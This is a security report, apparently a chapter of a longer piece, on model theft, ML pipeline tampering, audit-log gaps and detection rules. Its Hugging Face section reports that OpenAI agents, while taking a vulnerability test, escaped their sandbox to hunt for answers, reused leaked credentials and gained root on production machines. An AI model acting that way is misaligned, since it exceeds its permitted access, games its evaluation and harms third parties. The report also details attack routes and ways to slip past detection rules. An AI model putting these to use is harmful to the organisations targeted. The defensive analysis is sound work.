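In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports, but the theft convictions still stand. The judge found that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the time of the uploads that they would benefit the Chinese government, according to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

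NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

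### How thefts come to light

AT&T heard of its loss from the thief, and Google uncovered the earlier uploads after it learned about an investor conference. In 57% of the 2024 intrusions that Mandiant investigated, the victim also first learned of the break-in from outside. The attacker told the victim in 14% of cases, typically with a ransom note, and someone else, such as the police or a security company, did so in the other 43%. The median time to detection was 11 days overall, but 26 days when an outsider other than the attacker reported the intrusion. For 2025, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives an overall median of 14 days.

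These figures probably understate how long a quiet theft can last, because Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody discovered. About a fifth of its 2024 cases involved ransomware, and ransomware attackers normally announce themselves in order to get paid. The Snowflake thieves also wanted money, so they had to let people know what they had. A fraudster who copied the bank's model to test payments against it would want to keep the theft secret. The bank might never learn of it unless it found the download in its own records.

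## Making a pipeline run an attacker's changes

An attacker who cannot read the bank's full transaction history may still be able to change a program that can read it. Suppose the scientist's account can read only a sample of the transactions, while the pipeline that retrains the fraud model every night uses a job role that can read all of them. The pipeline fetches her latest code from the source store and runs it. If an attacker steals the credential she uses to save code and adds a few lines to it, that night's job will read the full history and, unless the bank limits where its machines can send data, pass the attacker a copy.

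The bank has delegated authority to the pipeline by giving the job role permission to read the transactions, so that nobody has to approve each run. The code determines what happens to the data, so anyone who can change the code has some control over how the job uses its permissions. So does anyone who can change the datasets or model files that the pipeline takes in. A list of the scientist's permissions would not reveal this control, because it would include the right to edit training code but not the job's access to the transactions.

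### The confused deputy

Computer scientists have long known a version of this problem. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write there. That directory also held Tymshare's billing file. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

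The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with authority from both the customer and Tymshare and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for which file.

The obvious fixes did not satisfy him. The compiler could refuse to write debugging notes in its own directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to put them there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then programmers would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a function that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

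Hardy's own solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also carries permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and Tymshare gives it another for the statistics, so the compiler never has to rely on a file name alone. A customer without a capability for the billing file can't give one to the compiler. Hardy had a professional interest in this solution because he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built an operating system on capabilities.

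The bank's pipeline is in a worse position than the compiler because the attacker writes the code it runs, whereas Tymshare's customer could choose only a file name for the compiler's own code to use. The bank's case is closer to what Hardy calls the companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which a program's author exploits the authority of the person who runs it.

Capabilities would also help the bank less, because the training job needs to read transactions, whereas the compiler never needed to write to the billing file on a customer's behalf. The bank could give the job a reference to one dataset instead of a role that covers the whole data lake. An attacker who changed the code could then reach only that dataset, but it may be the one the attacker wants.

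Later theory has a similar difficulty. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines a system that is free from such attacks. It relates this definition to information flow integrity, roughly the property that untrusted input cannot influence what it should not. The bank wants the scientist's edits to influence the job, so it cannot treat her account as untrusted, and the pipeline cannot distinguish her edits from code that an attacker saves with her credential.

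### Has the attacker gained privileges?

Whether an attacker who changes the training code has escalated privileges depends on which permissions count as granted to the stolen credential.

One answer is yes, because the attacker ends up with data that the stolen credential could not open. This argument is strongest when the job's own credential is stored on the machine, because the attacker's code can copy it and the attacker can then make requests as the job from somewhere else.

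The other answer is no, because nobody's permissions have changed. The scientist's account could edit code before the attack and still can, and the job role could always read the transactions. When the bank set up a pipeline that runs whatever she saves, it gave her account the job role's access, whether or not anyone wrote this down. Anyscale reasons similarly about Ray's open job interface.

The first answer fits the definition better when the job's role is broader than the stolen credential, because it is a stretch to say that the bank granted a permission it never noticed. If the role is no broader, the attacker gains nothing by going through the job, except perhaps concealment. But the second answer is the better guide to the bank's records, which will show no altered roles, only an authorised edit followed by a job reading data it is allowed to read.

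### Three demonstrations on SageMaker and Azure

In further red-team scenarios, Hawkins demonstrates three ways to get an attacker's changes to run on a machine-learning platform.

| What the attacker changes | Permission needed | Legitimate purpose | Identity under which the result runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Write access to the source store | Scientists update a program and the next job uses it | The role of the machine that runs the code |
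| A model file | Read and write access to model storage, and read access to the registry | Scientists and jobs save new versions of a model | The role of the service that loads the model |
| A notebook's start-up script | Full access to SageMaker | Administrators prepare a notebook's software each time it starts | Root, the account with full control of the notebook's machine, together with the notebook's role |

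In the first scenario, the attacker gets into a company's network by phishing and finds an access token for its source-code repository in a shared folder. The attacker searches the repository for a file that describes how to run a machine-learning project and adds an instruction that opens a remote connection. When automation fetches the new version and runs it on SageMaker, the attacker gets control of the machine without needing an AWS credential. The same thing would happen if an employee fetched the latest code by hand.

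Hawkins reports that such machines often hold credentials for other systems in their settings, including model registries and data lakes. One edit can therefore give an attacker valid credentials for several more systems. The source store records the edit, but under the name of the token's owner. Requiring a second person to approve each change would stop an attacker with only one token, provided that the reviewer reads the change closely.

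Replacing a model file works because some model files contain instructions as well as weights. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which can store instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries out those instructions when it loads the file. Hawkins finds such files in a downloaded model, adds his own instructions, and uploads the result to the location where the registry looks for the original. His instructions run only when somebody deploys the model. The attacker then controls the service that runs it, and at the bank could read each transaction sent for scoring and change the scores returned.

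On SageMaker, Hawkins does this with a credential that can read the registry but not edit it. He leaves the model's entry alone and overwrites the file it points to, so the reviewer's approval now applies to a file the reviewer has never seen. The bank can detect the change by comparing the file with a fingerprint taken at the time of approval, and Hawkins recommends a check of this kind. The overwriting is logged only if the bank has switched on object-level logging.

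His SageMaker scenario uses a ready-made policy that allows any operation on any file in AWS's storage service, but write access to the fraud model's location would be enough. Many identities have that access, including the notebook's role in AWS's simpler arrangement.

Python does what the format allows when it loads such a file, so the attack meets the first of the three tests of feature misuse. However, a security team could reasonably call it a vulnerability when a service loads pickle files without checking where they came from. A format that held only numbers would stop the attacker from putting instructions in the file, but the attacker could still substitute weights that gave certain payments a low score.

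The notebook scenario is weaker evidence about ordinary permissions. AWS lets users attach a script that runs whenever a notebook starts. An attacker who has found AWS keys in public code stops a notebook, attaches a script and starts the notebook again, and the script gives the attacker root control of the machine. Hawkins automated this attack, which another researcher, Or Azarzar, had already published using AWS's web pages. Hawkins describes the required access as administrative. Someone with that access could already start jobs and open notebooks, so the script mainly adds whatever passwords, data and wider permissions are on that machine.

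The route is still relevant to data scientists, because AWS's sample policy for that same notebook role allows every SageMaker operation. At a company that copied the sample, an ordinary notebook may have close to the access that Hawkins calls administrative. The attack is conspicuous, though. The scientist may notice that her notebook has restarted, and AWS logs administrative changes by default, including stopping the notebook, attaching the script and starting it again.

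### PyTorch's build machines

All of Hawkins's scenarios begin with a stolen credential, but in 2023 two researchers got into the pipeline of PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for building models, by correcting a typo.

PyTorch's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anybody can propose a change to a public project. GitHub can test a proposal automatically on a machine called a runner. According to the trade publication DevClass, GitHub deletes each of its own runners after one job, but an organisation that supplies its own machines can use one for many jobs. PyTorch supplied some of its own runners. GitHub advises against this for public projects, because strangers' code may then run on a machine that remains in use.

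By default, the pipeline needed a person's approval to run tests only when the proposal came from someone who had never contributed before. The researchers, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, submitted a correction to a text file. This made them contributors, so the pipeline ran their later proposals without approval (Willison, 2024, *14th January 2024*). Their next proposal changed the test instructions. Because PyTorch's machines kept running from one job to the next, the researchers could stay on them and wait for trusted jobs with stronger credentials.

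Praetorian, the security company behind the research, writes that the two could have added code directly to PyTorch's main version and uploaded malicious releases. They did neither, and instead reported the problem to Meta in August 2023 and published it in January 2024.

People who have described the case disagree on what to call it. Wiz (2024), another security company, lists it as research and names a software misconfiguration as the way in. Khan (2023), in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, uses "misconfiguration vulnerability" for a similar weakness he had found earlier in GitHub's own pipeline, for which GitHub paid him $20,000. Praetorian says that misconfigurations and GitHub "features" (its quotation marks) let the researchers elevate their privileges. So at least the people who carried out the attack think that misusing a pipeline's features can be privilege escalation.

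GitHub ran the proposed changes as documented, and PyTorch's settings allowed it, but PyTorch's maintainers had presumably never meant to let everyone who had ever fixed a typo run code on the project's machines. The case is much like an open Ray cluster, where the default also made the mistake easy.

The researchers suggested that PyTorch require approval for proposals from every outside contributor. PyTorch added other controls instead, and Meta told the researchers in October 2023 that it considered the issue mitigated. The researchers disagreed at the time, but when they published, they wrote that they had not examined the new controls closely enough to judge them.

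### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an outside contribution to a machine-learning pipeline led to a real break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a site where people publish models and datasets. Its servers automatically open uploaded datasets so that visitors can see some of the rows. AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used this service to get into Hugging Face's internal systems.

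Nobody at OpenAI intended this. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and they left their isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in the software that supplied them with packages.

OpenAI reports that on 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The agent confirmed that the accounts could publish to the site, then shared the credentials with the other agents. The next day an agent published a dataset containing a file that drew its contents from other files, which were on one of the Hugging Face machines that process datasets. When the machine opened the file to show its first rows, it returned its own settings, including credentials for the production environment.

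The agents then ran their own code by putting text in a dataset's configuration that the worker executed as a program. By the end they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also gained root access to at least one production machine and the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster.

The damage to customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

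Uploading the dataset meets all three tests of feature misuse. Hugging Face lets users publish datasets, the credentials were valid, and the company would not have allowed the upload had it known the purpose. The automatic processing that followed was routine, and the agents needed no special permission to start it.

The file disclosure is harder to classify. The file format lets one file refer to another by design, but Hugging Face's service was supposed to show the rows of an uploaded dataset, not secrets from the machine reading it. The disclosure therefore fails the first test, and Hugging Face treated it as a vulnerability. It also closely resembles Hardy's story. In both cases, an outsider supplied the name of a file and a program opened it with its own authority, though Hugging Face's program read the file and Tymshare's compiler overwrote one.

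Running code through the dataset's configuration clearly exploited a vulnerability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes both entry routes as ways to run code. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary Schneier quotes from it, the first route returned only the contents of files. OpenAI agrees with the later version. So the agents held a production credential before they ran any commands on Hugging Face's machines.

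After that, the intrusion only partly relied on legitimate features. The agents collected cloud and cluster credentials and used them to move between internal systems. Those steps probably count as feature misuse, because a system that accepts a valid credential is working as designed, although the credentials came from a vulnerability. Taking root control of a machine was privilege escalation by any definition. An attacker who began with permission to publish datasets ended with an administrator's powers, so it hardly matters here whether a deputy's authority counts as the attacker's own.

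The bank is less exposed to this kind of entry than Hugging Face, because the bank's fraud pipeline takes data from its own payment systems rather than from the public. An attacker would need a credential that can write to the data lake, which many scheduled jobs have.

### How Hugging Face noticed, and what it changed

Hugging Face itself found the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says that a correlation between several signals revealed the break-in. It does not name the signals, so outsiders can't tell whether the uploads, the workers' behaviour or the later use of credentials led to the agents' detection.

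Hugging Face was not especially quick to detect the attack. Its disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to earlier that week, and the first malicious dataset had gone up the Saturday before. According to extracts from the company's later account, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. OpenAI took longer, detecting suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered, and connecting it with the break-in a day later.

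The volume of activity made the investigation difficult. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them from 11 July, according to a chart in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the actions failed, and investigators had to find the steps that worked among thousands that didn't. An intruder who already knew the way in would have needed far fewer attempts and given the detectors much less to correlate.

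Investigators used language models to reconstruct the sequence of events, which Hugging Face says took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. While trying to stop the intrusion, its staff also happened to retrieve some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine that the agents had been using as a base. Matching these against the platform's records gave a more complete picture than those records alone would have.

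Hugging Face has closed both routes through its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials the agents had reached. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters can run. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

In the extracts that skybrian quotes, the company says a capable human attacker could have exploited the same weaknesses, including unsafe dataset processing, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Elastic, which sells security software, also calls the attack path familiar and says its existing rules cover those types of behaviour. Elastic wrote this after the event, when it knew what to look for. Such rules can also flag harmless jobs.

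Even after replacing credentials and closing the two routes, Hugging Face still needs its workers to open files from strangers as part of the service, and this is the delegation that the agents exploited. If somebody finds another fault in how the workers open those files, the damage will depend on what the workers' own credentials give access to.

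## What logs record and what they leave out

If the bank suspects that somebody has copied the fraud model, its investigators will probably start with the audit logs. At best they will learn which credential opened the model's file, when, and from which network address, but not who was using the credential or why. They may not learn even these details if the bank never switched on object-level logging.

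### What an entry contains

An audit log has one entry for each request it covers. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists the fields of an entry in CloudTrail, its logging service. They include the identity behind the request, the action, the time, the network address the request came from and the client (the program that sent it). An entry may also list the resources involved, such as a particular file, and it normally has an error code if the request failed.

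The storage logs described in Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* have similar fields and some extra ones. They record the size of each response and whether the client asked for only part of a file, so an investigator can tell a brief look at a model file from a full download. They also contain a fingerprint of the access token. If the scientist's token is used at her office and in another country within the same hour, the entries from both places will have the same fingerprint.

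Some log fields are easier to fake than others. The platform gets the identity from the credential and the time from its own clock, but the client supplies its own name. One of Hawkins's suggested searches of MLflow's logs looks for the name of his own theft tool, so it would miss a thief who had changed that name.

No field records the purpose of the request. Microsoft's entries have a field called "reason", but it records why the platform allowed or refused the request, such as a policy. Even if the bank made users type in a purpose, a thief could enter a false one, such as "weekly test".

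The identity field has a similar limit, since it shows only whose credential the platform accepted. When someone signs in through AWS's web pages, CloudTrail can record whether they gave a second proof of identity. That is good evidence about the sign-in but much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. In the device code phishing that Hawkins and Thompson demonstrated, the data scientist completes the second check herself, but every later entry for the attacker's requests has her name on it.

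### An invented theft

The following example is invented. Every night the bank runs a job that tests the fraud model on the previous day's transactions. The job and the scientist's notebook use the same role, as they can in AWS's simpler arrangement, and both reach the storage service through one gateway with a single network address. The bank has switched on object-level logging.

One night an attacker uses that role to copy the model. In one version, the attacker uses copied credentials for the role from a rented server abroad. In the other, the attacker gets into the scientist's notebook and runs the download there.

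| Field | Nightly evaluation job | Theft from a rented server | Theft from the notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fraud-model role | Fraud-model role | Fraud-model role |
| Action | Read a file | Read a file | Read a file |
| Resource | Fraud model, version 12 | Fraud model, version 12 | Fraud model, version 12 |
| Time | 02:10 | 02:14 | 02:14 |
| Source address | The bank's gateway | A hosting company abroad | The bank's gateway |
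| Client | AWS's Python library | AWS's Python library | AWS's Python library |
| Result | Success | Success | Success |

The theft from the rented server differs from the job in its source address and by four minutes in its start time. The time difference isn't evidence of theft, because a job can easily start late. The address is a good clue here because the bank's jobs always use the gateway, but it would be a poor one at a company whose scientists download models from home or while traveling.

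When the attacker works from the scientist's notebook, even the address in the log entry matches hers. An investigator who had only the two entries could not tell which one recorded the theft. The scientist would leave the same entry as the attacker if she checked a result in the middle of the night.

The match depends on choices the bank made. The identity field would differ if the notebook and the job had separate roles, and the source address would differ if they reached storage from separate addresses. So a log can fail to distinguish a theft from routine work because the organisation's routine programs share an identity and a route to storage.

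An attacker can also steal a model without adding an entry to the storage log. Suppose they change the evaluation program so that it sends a copy of the model elsewhere after testing it. The job reads the file at 02:10 as usual, and the program doesn't need to read it again to make the copy.

### Reads that never reach the log

The entries in the example exist only because the bank had switched on object-level logging. On AWS, this requires setting up a separate log, because CloudTrail's built-in event history doesn't include reads and writes of stored files, as AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* explains.

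That event history is free but goes back only 90 days. Ding's first uploads from Google were 19 months old when the company found them. A bank that relied on the free history would have lost even the administrative entries from that long ago.

AWS's default settings leave part of a model theft visible. Hawkins's search for thefts on SageMaker covers four kinds of event: listing the models, viewing a model's description, checking whether a storage location keeps old versions, and reading a file. CloudTrail should record the first three by default, because AWS treats requests about a resource's description or settings as administrative even when they change nothing. The bank would see somebody browsing the catalogue, as its staff do all day, but would have no record of the download.

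According to Google Cloud, the logs that record when someone reads data, configuration or descriptive information are typically off by default. BigQuery is an exception, because customers cannot turn its data access logs off. A thief who copies transactions out of BigQuery will therefore normally leave a record, but one who copies a model from Google's file storage may not.

Google also lets customers exempt chosen identities from these logs. Customers may be tempted to exempt a training job that reads millions of files, but anyone who steals that job's credential is then exempt too.

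According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*, Azure generates logs of file reads but does not keep them until the customer creates a setting that sends them somewhere. The customer has to do this for each resource and each category of event, and reads, writes and deletions are separate categories. A company can therefore have a complete record of changes to its models but no record of who downloaded them.

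Azure Machine Learning has its own logs, which the customer must also route somewhere before anyone can search them. One of them, described in Microsoft's *AmlModelsEvent*, records which identity read, created or deleted a model. Even if the bank had not turned on logging for the underlying storage, this log could show that somebody had looked up the fraud model.

Owners of an MLflow server run it themselves, so no cloud provider keeps this log for them. Hawkins writes that they need to start the server with several extra options to get a proper record of requests. These options are for gunicorn, a program that handles the server's web traffic, and a server that uses a different program would need different ones.

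| Platform | Log of file reads by default | How to get one | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Off | Set up a log that includes file events | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage and searching |
| Google Cloud | Off, except for some BigQuery services | Turn on Data Access logs | Possible charges for the extra volume |
| Azure | Generated but not kept | Create a setting for each resource and category | Charges for export and storage |
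| MLflow | Incomplete, according to Hawkins | Start the server with extra options | No fee, but the owner must store the log |

Cost is the usual argument for leaving these logs off. Google's administrative logs are free, but Datadog's *Cloud Audit Logging should be configured to track admin activity* warns that Google's Data Access logs can add charges. Microsoft also notes that ingesting and storing log data costs money.

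AWS charges ten cents per 100,000 logged events, so a training job that reads 100,000 files once adds ten cents to the bill. If the scientist runs fifty tuning jobs over a weekend, and each job streams all those files ten times, they generate 50 million events and add $50. Searching the log costs more. In AWS's example, sending 1,024 gigabytes of entries to its log-searching service costs $768.

The cost may justify not logging every read in a large data lake, but it is a poor reason not to log reads of finished models, which people and programs open far less often. AWS lets customers log file events for chosen storage locations only, so the bank could probably record every read of its fraud model for less than a dollar a month. AWS recommends this kind of logging for storage that holds sensitive or business-critical data.

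AWS also sells five-minute summaries of file events, which show things like how often programs used a resource and how many requests failed. One extra download of the fraud model would raise a count by one. The summaries cost three cents per 100,000 events on top of the ordinary charge, so they reduce the work of reading the log but not the price of collecting it.

A company can collect logs that no one monitors. Expel, which monitors its customers' systems for attacks, uses Google's Data Access logs to investigate alerts but does not offer monitoring of those logs. A customer who relied on Expel alone could use them to reconstruct a theft but would need some other sign to discover it.

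### Entries under a shared identity

Sometimes a log records an action under an identity that several people or programs share. AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity* describes this problem in Studio Classic, an older SageMaker workspace. CloudTrail's entries for access to files and other resources give only the role that the workspace used. This identifies the account if every scientist has a separate role, but if ten scientists share one, the log can't show which of their accounts opened the fraud model.

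Until September 2022, AWS had no setting for adding the name of a user's profile to the log entries from SageMaker Studio. *Now track user identity for API calls from Amazon SageMaker Studio* (2022) announced one, which administrators of Studio Classic still have to turn on. AWS notes that CloudTrail also does not identify which of SageMaker's separate notebook machines made a request if several share a role. AWS's remedy is a script that the customer has to set up.

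A newer feature, trusted identity propagation, passes the signed-in user's identity to other AWS services. According to AWS's *Setting up trusted identity propagation with SageMaker Studio*, it works only in domains that use IAM Identity Center, AWS's central sign-in service. A domain that uses AWS's other sign-in method can't switch. If the bank had chosen that method, it would presumably have to create a new domain and move its scientists over.

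Azure's storage has an older kind of shared identity, the account key. Any program that has the key can use it, and the log records a fingerprint of the key each time. If the bank had put one key in twenty notebooks, the log would show the same fingerprint for all twenty and for anyone who had copied the key from one of them.

In the invented example, adding profile names would have distinguished the notebook from the nightly job. Investigators would have seen the scientist's name beside the 02:14 read and could have asked her about it. They would still have needed her answer, or some other record, to learn that someone else had used her notebook.

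### The 86-second compromise

Log entries are hardest to use when they record the right identity but still look like routine work. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) gives an example from Azure Kubernetes Service, which Microsoft's customers use to run programs in containers across clusters of machines. Sharma and Sedai, security researchers at Microsoft, reconstructed the compromise from the service's records. Their short company blog post does not name a victim or say whether the affected system belonged to a customer.

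A malicious software package got into a container running a trained model. The package requested credentials from Azure's identity service, which issues them to programs so that nobody has to store a password in the code. The credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after the package arrived. The attacker did not need a catalogued vulnerability or a way to break out of the container.

Each recorded step had an ordinary explanation. Sharma and Sedai write that running programs install packages thousands of times a day across production clusters, so security teams have learned to ignore these installations. The request to the identity service was also routine, because well-designed programs on Azure are supposed to get their credentials that way. According to Sharma and Sedai, legitimate and malicious programs contact the same address and send the same headers, the descriptive lines that accompany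 a web request.

The claim about the identity service is convincing even without a sample, because the malicious code ran in the same container as the real program and could request credentials in the same way. The claim that security teams ignore package installations is plausible, but the post includes no survey or count of teams to support it. It is also plausible that almost every pipeline the researchers analysed loaded model files without scanning them, but the post doesn't give the number of pipelines.

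Only two of the post's main claims come with exact figures. The first figure, 86 seconds, describes a single case, and Sharma and Sedai say breaches lasting hours or days are still the norm. The second, 51%, is the share of workload identities they observed that were completely inactive. They don't report how many identities they observed, over what period, or how long an identity had to be idle to count as inactive.

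The 51% only partly supports their claim that attackers can abuse workload identities unnoticed. An unused identity should be the easiest kind to monitor, because any use of it is unusual. The identity in the reconstruction belonged to a running program with legitimate reasons to request credentials, so the figure does little to explain why those requests looked normal. It does suggest that many organisations have identities they could delete.

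Sharma and Sedai blame the difficulty of detecting these attacks on the choice of what to treat as suspicious, rather than on any lack of detection tools. In a related talk, they offered searches that customers could run. A package installation followed within two minutes by a request for credentials is a more specific clue than either step alone. But a harmless program that installs its packages when it starts and then signs in to Azure would produce the same two steps. The post doesn't report how often this happens.

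The short interval also leaves little time to respond. AWS offers summaries every five minutes, but the credentials could be stolen before the first one was ready.

### From one entry to several logs

A single log entry from feature misuse can be indistinguishable from one left by normal activity, as in the theft from the notebook. This is less often true of a series of entries, although people often describe feature misuse as indistinguishable from normal activity.

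Every night, the bank's evaluation job reads the model, reads the previous day's transactions and writes its scores, in that order. The thief in the notebook only reads the model. Most thieves would also have to find out which models the bank has. In Hawkins's SageMaker demonstration, the attacker lists the models before downloading one. The evaluation job doesn't need to list the models, because its settings already contain the model's name. An investigator can search a log for sequences of actions like these.

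A series of log entries is more useful for detecting misuse of a credential stolen from a scheduled job than one stolen from a scientist, because people behave less regularly than scheduled jobs. A new colleague learning what the bank has built may also list the models, read their descriptions and download a few. An attacker who has watched the evaluation job could read the same files in the same order. If the attacker has changed the evaluation program, the storage log can contain exactly the usual series, because the usual job produced it.

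Logs from other systems can reveal some of these thefts. On the night of the notebook theft, the storage log lists two reads of the fraud model, but the record of scheduled jobs lists only one job. The notebook's records might show a session that began shortly before the second read. If the bank records its network traffic, it can see a large transfer to an unfamiliar address soon after. For the altered evaluation program, the source store lists an edit under the scientist's name, and she can say that she didn't make it.

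Hugging Face found its July 2026 intrusion by combining several signals. This method can fail when one of the records is false, as Google's badge records were while Ding was in China.

To combine logs, investigators need a value that the entries share. When a request from one AWS account uses a resource in another, CloudTrail gives both accounts' entries the same identifier. Azure's storage entries have an identifier for matching them with other logs. Without a shared identifier, investigators have to match entries by identity and time. A shared role makes the identity less useful, and the time helps less when dozens of jobs read the same data in the same minute. Entries can also arrive late, or AWS may correct them afterwards, so an immediate search can miss something that a search the next day would find.

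Even complete logs may not reveal a theft by the scientist herself. If she keeps a copy after her usual Monday test, the records will match those from any other Monday, because her first unusual act is whatever she does with the copy on her own computer. The bank will have a record of that only if it monitors that computer too.

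## Audit rules that match sequences of actions

A rule that flagged every read of the fraud model would flag the scientist each Monday and the evaluation job each night. The bank can narrow the rule by requiring several actions from one identity within a set time. Suppose that on an ordinary day 200 identities read stored files, 60 list the bank's models, and 15 do both. A rule that requires both actions leaves 15 identities to check instead of 200. Each further requirement can only shrink that group, but it also gives a thief another way to escape detection, by skipping that one action.

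### IBM's rule for model theft

Hawkins's search for model thefts on SageMaker flags any identity that lists the models, views a model's description, reads a stored file and checks whether a storage location keeps old versions, all from one network address within 24 hours. He doesn't mention a required order, so the actions can apparently happen in any order. The search can find a match only if object-level logging is turned on.

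Hawkins shows the rule detecting one theft, which he simulated himself and wrote the rule to catch. He does not report how many harmless identities it would flag, and no independent test appears to have been published since. In the slides for a 2025 talk, he describes himself as a specialist in attacks and says he is not a "detection engineer", so the rule is probably best treated as a starting point.

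Copying a file doesn't require the check on old versions, and Hawkins doesn't explain why he included it. His theft tool probably makes that request as part of its download, in which case the rule partly describes the behavior of one tool. Listing the models is a better clue to theft in general, but a thief who has found the file's location in a notebook can copy it without listing them.

The table below applies the rule to invented activity at the bank. It also covers Hawkins's rule for replaced models, which requires the same four actions plus a write to storage.

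| Activity | Lists models | Views a description | Reads files | Checks for old versions | Writes files | Rules matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly evaluation job | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Scientist's Monday download | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| New colleague exploring the registry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on her software | No | Possibly theft |
| Weekly backup of every model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
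| Thief using Hawkins's tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Theft |
| Thief who knows the file's location | No | No | Yes | No | No | None |

The backup job matches both rules because it takes the same actions as an attacker thoroughly stealing the bank's models would. The bank could exempt the job's identity from the rules, but that would be especially risky because its credential can read every model.

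Shared roles cause a different kind of false alarm. Suppose the scientist's notebook and the evaluation job use the same role and gateway. The scientist lists the models and views a description at noon, the job reads the model at 02:10, and another program with the same role checks for old versions. The rule can match even though no one person or program did all four things. Giving each person and program a separate role would prevent this.

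A thief can evade the rule by listing the models with one stolen credential and downloading them with another, or by changing address or waiting two days between the steps. The bank could extend the window to a week, but more of its staff would then match the rule during normal work.

### Replaced models and altered notebooks

Because the replacement rule requires everything the theft rule requires, it can't find an attack that the theft rule misses. The bank can use it to prioritize alarms, since it would want to look first at an identity that has also written to storage.

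As Hawkins describes the rule, though, the write can be to any file. The rule would therefore match a colleague who explores the registry, downloads a model and saves a page of results that afternoon, or someone who loads an existing model to continue its training. The bank could remove most of these matches by requiring the write to be to the file that the same identity had just read. An attacker who arrives with a substitute model would still escape both versions of the rule, because they don't need to read the original first.

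Hawkins also has a rule for the attack on notebook start-up scripts. It matches an identity that lists the notebooks, creates a script, changes a notebook's settings, and stops and starts a notebook, again from one address within 24 hours. Unlike his other SageMaker rules, it needs only the log that AWS keeps by default, but it can also match an administrator who is updating the software on a notebook.

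One alternative is to examine the script itself. Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Notebook Lifecycle Configuration With Suspicious Script Content* (2026) flags start-up scripts that contain signs of an attack, such as commands that open a remote connection, collect the machine's credentials, or download a program and immediately run it. It also covers edits to existing scripts, which Hawkins's list of actions omits. An administrator's ordinary set-up script would usually not trigger the rule.

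Elastic warns that harmless scripts sometimes contain the same signs and that the rule misses disguised scripts. For full coverage, Elastic recommends a broader rule that flags every change to a start-up script. A bank that rarely changes these scripts could probably review each change.

### Joining logs on Azure and searching them on MLflow

On Azure, the evidence that a model was replaced is spread over several logs. The storage log shows that somebody read and wrote a file, while the platform's own logs show that somebody looked up a model and its registered storage location. Hawkins's Azure rule combines these logs. In his test, the results listed the compromised account, the replaced files and the model they belonged to, which is much more useful to an investigator than file names alone.

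The rule matches entries by subscription, which is the unit Azure bills, and by resource group, a set of resources that administrators manage together. Hawkins doesn't say that the entries must also share an identity. If the whole fraud team works in one resource group, the rule might combine one member's look at a model with another member's unrelated write.

A stricter match should often be possible, because Microsoft's log of model events records the identity behind each event. The match would fail where several notebooks share a storage account key.

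Hawkins's slides list nine rules. The six for Azure Machine Learning cover browsing, theft and replacement of both models and datasets. The three for SageMaker cover model theft, model replacement and notebook scripts, so no SageMaker rule is aimed at copying the bank's transaction history.

For MLflow, Hawkins offers three text searches instead of a combined rule. They find the name of his own tool, searches of the model registry, and downloads of model files. A match for the tool's name is almost certainly worth investigating, but the download search finds every download that passes through the server, including the scientist's. Hawkins recommends sending the logs to a central system, where the bank could at least look for users who searched the registry and then downloaded something.

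Other rules also depend on the name a program reports for itself. Elastic's *AWS API Activity from Uncommon S3 Client by Rare User* (2026) flags activity from two desktop programs that move files in and out of Amazon's storage. Both are legitimate, but Elastic says that companies rarely use them and that attackers have used them to copy data. Elastic rates the alert as low severity.

### Rules from Elastic, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks

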